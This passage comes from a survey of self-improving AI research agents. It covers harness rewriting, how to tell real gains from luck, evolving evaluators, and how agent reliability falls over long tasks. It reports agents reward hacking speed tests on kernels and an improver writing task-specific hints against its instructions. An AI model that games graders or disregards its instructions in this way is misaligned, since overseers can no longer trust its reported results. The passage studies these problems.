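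In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. If the rewrite earns a higher grade, it becomes the new best version. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't win just by using a larger one. The hidden grading also made a difference, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the best version on the public scores but not on the private ones.

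The outer agent in the main run was a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and rewrote research agents that ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. None of the rewritten agents replaced it during the run. The main run therefore shows an agent getting better at research tasks, but it doesn't show an agent improving itself.

### What eight days of rewriting produced

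The run took eight days and covered 100 versions, the original and 99 proposed rewrites. Seven rewrites were improvements, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. They raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, past the human-built agent's 0.749. Two repeat runs produced only two and four improvements, so the seven may have been luck.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents from steps 47 and 85, which they call AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅, on four benchmarks that the run had not used. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses past machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research code. The WeatherBench 2 task, improving a physics-based weather model, is unlike anything in the run. Higher scores are better in every column.

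| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

AIDE₈₅ clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench and roughly matched it on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. On the weather task, both rewritten agents found much the same solution in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one at most once. Nearly all of these gains came by step 47, and the next 38 steps brought a clear improvement only on ALE-Bench.

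The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. AIDE₈₅ instead divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution in case progress has stalled. It also replaces the full history of attempts in each prompt with a short summary, and adds recent error messages when bugs are common. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench, over 40 times shorter on WeatherBench 2 and about 50 times shorter on the other two. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget pays for more attempts.

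Not every change was useful. AIDE₈₅ has a rule to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it over the held-out runs. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case if a single one failed.

The researchers also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that was not in the run. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models, and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. The rate was 55% of 38 cases for the starting agent, 39% for both AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent, and 32% for AIDE₈₅. AIDE₈₅ had three fewer cases than the human-built agent. The count also includes kernels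 that were fragile but did not exploit the test, so the improved agents' lower rates may reflect more careful engineering as much as less exploitation.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues then used a rewritten agent, AIDE₄₇, as the improver in what they call the ignition test. AIDE₄₇ controlled the outer loop in three runs, and the human-built agent controlled it in three others. All six runs started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve and lasted 50 steps.

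| Agent in the improver's seat | Average final grade | Steps until the average levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₄₇ | 0.780 | About 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | About 40 |

The final grades differ by only 0.002, less than the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that the researchers treat as noise when they compare single rewrites. AIDE₄₇ seems to have reached its grade in half the time. A better improver would do that if something else, such as the model or the fixed budget, kept the grade near 0.78. The main run also ended close to that level, at 0.778. If there is such a limit, only speed, not the final grade, can show which improver is better.

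The evidence on speed is weak. Each curve shows the best grade so far, averaged over three runs. That grade never falls, so one lucky rewrite early in one run lifts the average for all the steps that follow. The researchers call the result inconclusive and claim only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse at improving.

The result isn't evidence against compounding either. With three runs on each side, the test would probably have detected only an enormous difference. It also compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent, which had a grade of 0.749 and two years of development behind it, rather than with the starting agent AIDE₄₇ descends from, which had a grade of 0.703. AIDE₄₇ could have become a far better improver than the starting agent and still only have matched the human-built one. A third set of runs, with the starting agent as the improver, would show whether the rewriting had improved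 this ability at all.

### How many runs would decide it

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the true difference relative to the standard deviation between runs. The table gives the number of runs per improver needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs for each improver |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3 |
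| 1 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 394 |

Suppose final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true difference were the observed 0.002, confirming it would take 394 runs for each improver, or 788 in all. At the main run's pace, 50 steps take about four days, so doing these runs one after another would take more than eight years. Confirming an advantage of 0.01 would take only 17 runs each, or 34 in all. Those would take about 136 days one after another, and much less in parallel.

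Speed would be easier to test. Researchers could choose a target grade in advance and count the steps each run takes to reach it. If the true averages were 20 and 40 steps and the standard deviation was 20, 17 runs for each improver would again be enough. Researchers would also need to check the final agents on held-out tasks, as Srikanth and colleagues point out, because an improver could reach the target sooner by fitting the grading tasks more closely. Harder tasks, with more room above 0.78, would let researchers test whether a better improver reaches higher grades as well as improving faster.

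If AIDE₄₇ won such a test, the best agent from its runs could be the improver in a second test with the same starting agent. The ratio of the second gain to the first would give the earliest direct estimate of *r* for a research agent.

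## Telling a real improvement from luck or extra attempts

A loop that keeps whatever scores best can only select for differences that its test detects. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge article from July 2026, Alex Iacob, who works on self-improving agents there, says that such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". That is slightly too strong, because an edit can help in ways that no test detects, and ELITE's agents improved without any benchmark scores. But the loop can't select such edits over useless ones. A score can also rise without the agent improving, because the agent got lucky, made more attempts or adapted to the particular tasks in the test. The swap test has the same problems, since it measures improvers by the scores of the agents they produce.

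### How chance picks a winner

Suppose a loop produces 100 candidates, each exactly as good as its parent, which solves 50% of tasks in the long run. On a test of about 280 tasks, each candidate's score has a standard error of 3 points, so most score between 47% and 53%. The loop keeps only the highest scorer. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 57.5%. The loop therefore records a gain of about 7.5 points even though the winner is no better than its parent.

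With only 4 candidates, the false gain would be about 3 points. With 100 candidates and a test of 60 tasks, a common size in these experiments, it would be about 16 points.

The winner then becomes the next parent, with a recorded score of 57.5%. If the loop doesn't test it again, a child that is truly 3 points better needs another 4.5 points of luck to replace it, which has only a 7% chance of happening. The loop can also accept harmful changes by luck. If the comparison between parent and child has a standard error of 3 points, a child that is truly 3 points worse will still win about one time in six. When it wins, it will appear 1.6 points better on average.

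In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how large this effect is. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three jobs: classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored the results on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, so most of the versions the loop could choose from were harmful.

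The main study had eight runs per setting and a plan fixed in advance. Loops that chose with 16 test items finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points for loops that used 256 items. On the bank messages, the reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

A bigger test doesn't always produce a better agent, though. It raised the real gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smallest model, but made no clear difference in mathematics. Hu and Tang also studied GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, which gained 18.5 points on question classification with 16 test items and 19.0 with 256. The smaller test did almost as well because it was cheaper, which let GEPA find ten times as many candidates for the same money. A small test can therefore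 be a sensible way to search, as long as nobody treats its score as the real gain.

These experiments changed instructions, not tools or code. Agents' results vary more from run to run than answers to short questions do, which would make the problem worse according to Hu and Tang's model.

### Harness evolution against repeated sampling

Extra attempts can raise a score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewriting a harness achieves more than using the same number of attempts on the tasks directly.

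They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The agents started with a minimal harness whose only tool ran terminal commands. Each method had a budget of five rounds or attempts per task:

- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement revises the previous attempt each time.
- Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks, using a published method called AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering).
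- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

The researchers ran everything twice, once without the benchmark's tests and once with the test results as feedback. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | pass@1 without tests | pass@1 with tests | Solved at least once in five, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
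| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

With tests, repeated sampling scored 82.0% and harness evolution scored 69.7%, but this comparison favors repeated sampling. It used the tests to pick its answer, so it succeeded whenever any of its five attempts did. If harness evolution also gets credit for any success in five attempts, the gap shrinks to 3 points. Without tests, the model had to choose among its own five answers, and repeated sampling led by 4.9 points.

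An agent working on a new bug report doesn't have the hidden tests, so it could not reach 82% this way. It would also need five attempts at every new task, whereas an improved harness can be reused. Harness evolution should therefore do best on new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on 10 others and running it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

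The held-out test was fairly small. Each harness got 204 attempts (two runs of 34 tasks with three models), so the average change has a standard error of roughly 4 or 5 points, and the test could have missed a real gain of that size. The search was also short. Still, the result shows that a higher score on the tasks used in the search is poor evidence of a better harness.

### Why rewriting helped in games

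The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. A game's score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with a person. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions and began with a harness that people had carefully designed for such games.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
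|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent can update its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also write skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Claude did better with the fully editable harness than with the fixed one in 19 of the 25 games and worse in four. The agents' tools included one that compares successive screens and one that maps how a game's states connect. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8 with the fixed harness to a perfect 100. Memory alone had not helped there, so the new skills and tools probably caused the improvement.

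On five longer games from EdgeBench, another benchmark, agents that could revise their harness during a 12-hour session also did better. Claude's average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. These agents started with Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses the models' makers provide.

Games suit rewriting better than terminal tasks do. An agent that writes a map-making tool early in a game can use it for hundreds of moves, while most terminal tasks end before a new tool can save more work than it took to write. Games also give constant feedback on progress, which shows the agent whether a change is working. Their rules are unfamiliar, so the agent has much more to discover. Wang and colleagues suspect that a basic prompt and a terminal are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks the model can solve at all.

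The aim was also different in the games, where each agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing and the researchers scored it on that same game. The agent needed the kind of specialisation that would count as overfitting on Terminal-Bench. The results are good evidence that an agent can build useful tools during a long task, but they don't show that those tools help with other games.

### Why some teams report gains on new tasks

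Two other teams have reported gains on tasks not used in the search. In *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the improver may not write anything into the harness that refers to a particular task. It also asks the agent where the harness hindered it and checks the answers against the record of the run. The team evolved a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450.

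*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessLens, a system that chooses a different set of test tasks for each edit. Some tasks involve the behaviour the edit is meant to change, and others could reveal damage elsewhere. The system keeps an edit only if the records show that the edit caused an improvement and the score also rises on a second set of mostly new tasks. The researchers tried it with three existing harnesses (OpenCode, Codex and Pi), using 30 tasks per benchmark for the search. The table shows the averages for the three harnesses, next to the results for HarnessCompass and AHE.

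| System and benchmark | Held-out score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| HarnessLens, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.7% | 35.6% |
| HarnessLens, customer service for a shop | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| HarnessLens, customer service for a bank | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| HarnessLens, hard database queries | 38.4% | 45.4% |
| AHE, SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 60.4% |

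Weak starting harnesses can't explain the pattern, although they leave more to fix. HarnessCompass and the AHE run on Terminal-Bench both started with little more than a terminal command, but only HarnessCompass made a large gain. HarnessLens started with complete products in everyday use and still improved the database work.

Model strength is harder to rule out as an explanation. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, while HarnessCompass switched extended reasoning off. A model that reasons at length may already plan and check its work, so a harness that tells it to do so adds little. But GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model in the Terminal-Bench experiment, didn't benefit either. When HarnessCompass tested its finished harness on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the held-out score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, a smaller gain than GPT-5.4's.

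Room for improvement on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a gain either. HarnessLens began Terminal-Bench 2.0 with about two thirds of the tasks unsolved, but two of its three harnesses ended with the same scores they started with, and the third gained less than two tasks out of 59.

The rules for accepting edits seem to matter. In HarnessCompass, banning task-specific edits alone raised the held-out score to 58.4%. Adding the agent's own complaints then raised the score on the 50 search tasks from 62% to 66% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%, a clear case of overfitting. The held-out score rose to 60.4% when the system developed code and written guidance separately and merged only the compatible edits.

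Xu and colleagues tested their rules on OpenCode. When HarnessLens used a fixed or random set of test tasks, it found no edit worth keeping on any of three benchmarks. When it accepted edits on score alone, scores improved on the shop benchmark but not on the bank or database ones. The differences in these comparisons are small, since the full system's gain on the database benchmark was about six tasks.

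Even good rules can't produce a general improvement unless the tasks have something in common. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the database tasks require the same decision, such as how to ask for the largest or smallest value, so one correction helps with several of them. Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common, and the one broad rule they describe testing there solved no additional tasks and broke something that had worked. SWE-bench Verified is closer to the database case because its 500 tasks come from only 12 codebases, with 231 of them from Django. HarnessCompass's held-out tasks were therefore new bugs in largely familiar codebases.

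Task similarity fits the results best of these explanations, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could do so by evolving a harness on some codebases and testing it only on others.

### Hints, faulty tasks and reward hacking

An improver that reads failed runs can raise the score by writing down details of those particular tasks. In the accounting example, it might note which file contains the date error, which would help the next run fix that bug quickly but would be useless for any other program. In 1,000 harness experiments that Henry Pan reported in May 2026, the improver wrote task-specific hints into the harness even though its instructions told it not to. HarnessCompass also states its ban in the improver's instructions. An independent check of each edit, such as a search for task names and file names, would not depend on the improver following its instructions.

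Faulty tasks create a different problem, because an agent can fail them without doing anything wrong. *The Limits of Prompt Based Self Improvement in Language Model Agents* describes an audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. All 74 had problems with the benchmark, and only 35 also showed a fault in the agent. Because the audit covered only tasks with many failures, it doesn't measure how common such problems are overall. But an improver also concentrates on failures, and it could easily add rules to the harness that only make up for a bad test. Terminal-Bench has had similar problems, and version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, which HarnessLens used.

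Reward hacking is more serious, because selection can strengthen it even if no agent set out to cheat. A candidate that happens to satisfy the grader without doing the work scores well, becomes a parent and passes on its method. A longer search is more likely to find a flaw in the grader that allows this.

### Hidden grades, regression tests and stricter rules

Hidden grading, which AIDE² used, stops an agent from tuning its work to the data that decide its grade. It doesn't remove luck, because the outer loop still picks the highest of many hidden grades, and that grade usually overstates true performance a little.

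A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Self-Harness relies on regression tests, but their results depend on how noisy they are. Zhang and colleagues reported large Terminal-Bench gains for Self-Harness on tasks that were also used to choose which edits to keep. When Xu and colleagues ran it and scored it on tasks that weren't used to choose edits, its Terminal-Bench average fell by 1.9 points. They used a different model and fuller starting harnesses, so this isn't a direct replication. Across all four benchmarks, Self-Harness finished below its starting point in 5 of 12 cases. HarnessLens never finished below its starting point, because it returns the original harness if no edit passes its checks.

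Another approach is to demand stronger statistical evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (Hu and Tang, 2026) runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts only those where the results differ. The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the new version wins, halves it each time the old one wins, and accepts the change if the stake reaches a set level. For a 5% risk of accepting a useless change, that level is 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. The 5% risk applies to each decision separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless changes could still accept up to five on average.

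Strict rules also reject good changes. Hu and Tang tried three alternatives to keeping the best version, and none gave better results over whole runs. On question classification, using a conventional significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain with one model and 12.3 with another. The rules in HarnessCompass and HarnessLens may have worked better because they depend on what an edit contains or how it changed the agent's behaviour, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

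Hu and Tang recommend measuring an agent's improvement on items that were never used to choose a change. In their loops, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 such items used a tenth of the search budget. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

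### An evaluator that changes with the agent

A fixed test eventually stops distinguishing good agents from better ones, and some jobs, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agent.

The system searches through agents as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but each entry in its archive contains an evaluator as well as an agent that does the task. It divides the search into periods and uses one frozen evaluator to grade all the agents in each period, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, it tests new evaluators on examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a new evaluator replaces the current one if it did better on these examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator,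 because scores from different evaluators can't be combined.

For coding, the researchers added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's ordinary tests and compared the system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine that keeps its evaluators fixed. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort solved 68.8% in a basic harness, 75.0% in the harness from the fixed-evaluator search, and 82.1% in the Red Queen harness. At equal search cost, the two searches had found about equally good agents, but the fixed-evaluator search then stopped improving while the Red Queen search kept improving. The lead may be only a few tasks, since 75.0% and 82.1% are both whole multiples of 1/28, which suggests a small test set. On Polyglot, the lead was 71.7% to 69.9%.

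For paper writing, the evaluator was the only source of feedback. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with AI-written and human papers.

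A panel of four AI reviewers then accepted 40.5% of papers from the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% from the writer produced by the fixed search. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search, but without it the figures are still 43.7% and 25.7%. No human reviewed the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, which may not mean it writes better science.

The gains in mathematics were less clear. The best Red Queen agent's proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for olympiad problems. Without the Red Queen's own grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The human-designed system also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of proofs compared with 48.3%.

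The evolving evaluator still depends on a fixed test, because each new version has to perform well on the same labelled examples. If a better reviewer wouldn't score higher on those examples, the evaluator stops improving too. Iacob and colleagues recognise this limit and try to get past it with the collection of wrongly accepted papers. Using that collection made the reviewer fairer but less accurate on the human-labelled papers, where it agreed with the conferences' decisions 80% of the time.

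## Errors and context limits in long runs

Even with a perfect evaluator, an agent can make hundreds of model calls before it has a harness edit to evaluate, and a mistake in any of them may ruin the edit. The record of those calls must also fit in the context window alongside the agent's tools and notes. Both problems limit how long an agent can work on itself unattended.

### How small errors multiply

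Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then

*p*ⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails most 100-step tasks. Raising that to 99.9% lets it take about ten times as many steps at the same overall reliability, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible.

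The formula describes the steps within one round of self-improvement better than it describes a series of rounds. If an edit fails its tests, the loop discards it and tries another, so only errors that pass the tests carry over to later rounds. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a usable edit each round would produce about 40 in 80 rounds, although it would have almost no chance of producing 80 in a row. AIDE² could therefore run for eight days even if none of its agents could work that long without a mistake.

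### Ord's half-life model

Steps are hard to count, because one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task instead by how long it takes a person. The model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

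*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

To find the longest task an agent can do with reliability *q*, solve the equation for *t*:

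*t* = *h* × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5)

An agent reaches 80% reliability on tasks 0.322 times as long as its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a one-hour half-life, it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of about 9 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 52 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the task roughly tenfold.

Ord thought the simplest explanation for a constant hazard rate was that each task is a chain of subtasks, all of which have to succeed. If so, the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

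### Checking the model against METR's measurements

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates the time horizon, its measure of task length. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

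The 80% horizons turn out shorter than the half-life model predicts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found them to be 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, where Ord's model implies about 3 times. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis that fitted METR's data with one extra parameter, *k*:

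*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

The half-life model is the case where *k* = 1. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people. The table compares both versions with METR's figures for three models from 2025. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's first paper, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

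| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (METR) | Predicted with *k* = 1 | Predicted with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 30 min | 14 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |

All three measured values lie between the two predictions. But this check is weaker than it looks because METR calculates its 80% horizons from its own fitted curve, so the comparison is partly between two formulas.

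The choice of formula matters most far from the 50% point. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 0.1% chance of completing a ten-hour task if *k* = 1, and a 6% chance if *k* = 0.6. Its 99% horizon is 52 seconds in the first case and 3 seconds in the second. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the version with *k* does, and that the data are not enough to determine which is right. The measurements are least informative at the very high reliability an agent would need to be left alone with its own code.

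METR's recent figures are much higher and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. As models solved more of the tasks, the results also became more sensitive to the method of analysis. Fixing a modelling mistake in March cut METR's 50% horizons for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

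On November 20, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours under the half-life model, or 7 to 10 hours using the ratios that Kwa and colleagues found.

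Most of the human times in the update are estimates, so the exact lengths are doubtful. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is better established, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

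The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

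### Whether agents fail faster or slower as they go

If the hazard fell during a run, an agent that had survived the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next few. But the average hazard across tasks can fall even if it doesn't fall on any single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% on two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, that would square to 20% on four-hour tasks, but the average is 36%, because by two hours the agent has failed nearly all of the harder tasks and the surviving runs are mostly on easier ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

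*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the kind METR and Ord used can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task can help test for this. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are exactly as likely to both succeed as one run of a comparable two-hour task is to succeed. If the hazard rises, the two-hour run is less likely to succeed than the pair, so the task that matches the pair is less than two hours long.

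Zhao applied this test to METR's data on repeated runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the newer of two data sets, the typical strong model succeeded in both of two runs of a task about as often as it succeeded in one run of a task 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. This result depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and it was not robust in that dataset. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the result was unclear for all ten of the strongest models.

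The hazard would rise if early errors cause later ones, but also if tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run agents on the same task cut off at several lengths, and to insert errors on purpose to see whether the agents recover. METR's data contain only one length of each task.

### Repair, repeated failures and tested tools

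Agents can notice and correct their mistakes, but the step formula treats every mistake as final. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and corrects nine in ten of those errors before they do damage, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. Unlike a crash or a failed test, a plausible wrong number may go unnoticed for the rest of the run.

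The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but an agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. METR looked at six runs of GPT-5 on each task of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. The agent solved about a third of the tasks every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on every run, it would have had the same result in all six runs on only 3% of tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian which found that, across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

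This makes retrying less useful than the average score implies. If an agent had an even chance on every task, at least one of three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and an even chance on the mixed third of tasks, that falls to 63%. More attempts can't help with tasks the agent never solves, which require a new tool, a different harness or a better model.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents RiseHarness, a system for mixed tasks, which an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails with the same model and harness. RiseHarness compares a successful run with a failed one and describes what the harness should have done differently. It then checks a separate record of what the harness actually did, since the agent's own record may not show that a command never ran or that part of its output was missing.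 Next, it groups problems that share a cause and looks at how other harnesses handle them. It adopts a change only if the overall success rate rises in repeated runs. The agent has already solved these tasks, so the system aims only to make it solve them reliably.

A stored tool can also remove steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and a tested program replaces 60 of them with one call that works 99.9% of the time. This raises the chance of completing the task from 37% to 67%. But the tool has to be more reliable than the steps it replaces combined. In the office tasks described earlier, 94.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls to its stored tools succeeded. At that rate, a tool improves reliability only if it replaces more than six such steps, though the agent can often see that a call has failed and try something else.

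### Faults that later tools inherit

A fault in a stored tool recurs every time the agent uses it, whereas a slip in one step may not happen again on the next attempt. The fault also affects any tool that calls the faulty one. In the accounting example, if the search program skips one folder, the testing tool never covers the code in that folder, and the tool that undoes bad edits keeps edits that break that code. Reading the code of these two tools would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the search program.

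The risk grows with the depth of the library. If each tool has a 2% chance of a hidden fault, a new tool that depends directly or indirectly on 20 earlier ones has about a one in three chance of inheriting at least one fault (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Shared tools also save work on repairs, because once the agent finds a fault in the search program, correcting it there corrects it in everything built on that program.

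Faults in testing tools are worse than faults in other tools because they affect what the agent keeps. If one new tool in ten is faulty and the agent's tests catch 80% of the faulty ones, 2% of new tools enter the library with a fault. If the agent then rewrites its testing tool and the new version catches only 40%, the share rises to 6%. Faulty tools keep entering at this higher rate until somebody repairs the tests, whereas a bad change that passes by luck is a single mistake.

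Notes can also pass on errors. If an agent wrongly concludes that tests fail because a database is offline and records this as a fact, later sessions may ignore real failures. Similarly, in *SkillsBench*, a skill's firm statement about millimetres misled both attempts that used it. But ELITE's merging step corrected one copy's dangerous text-replacement tool before it could spread.

These single cases don't give a rate. To measure one, researchers could plant a known fault in a stored tool partway through a run, then count how many later tools depend on it and how many rounds pass before the agent finds it. A parallel run with the correct tool would show how much the fault worsened the results. Without such a test, we can't tell whether agents fix errors in their tool libraries faster than they add them.

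### What a large library costs

A tool takes up context before the agent uses it, because the model has to read what the tool does and how to call it. If the descriptions average 300 tokens, 200 tools take 60,000 tokens, or 30% of a 200,000-token window. With tool results of 1,000 tokens each, the agent then has room for at most 140 results instead of 200. The same descriptions would take 6% of a million-token window. The harness also has to supply them with every call to the model, which comes to 6 million tokens over 100 calls.

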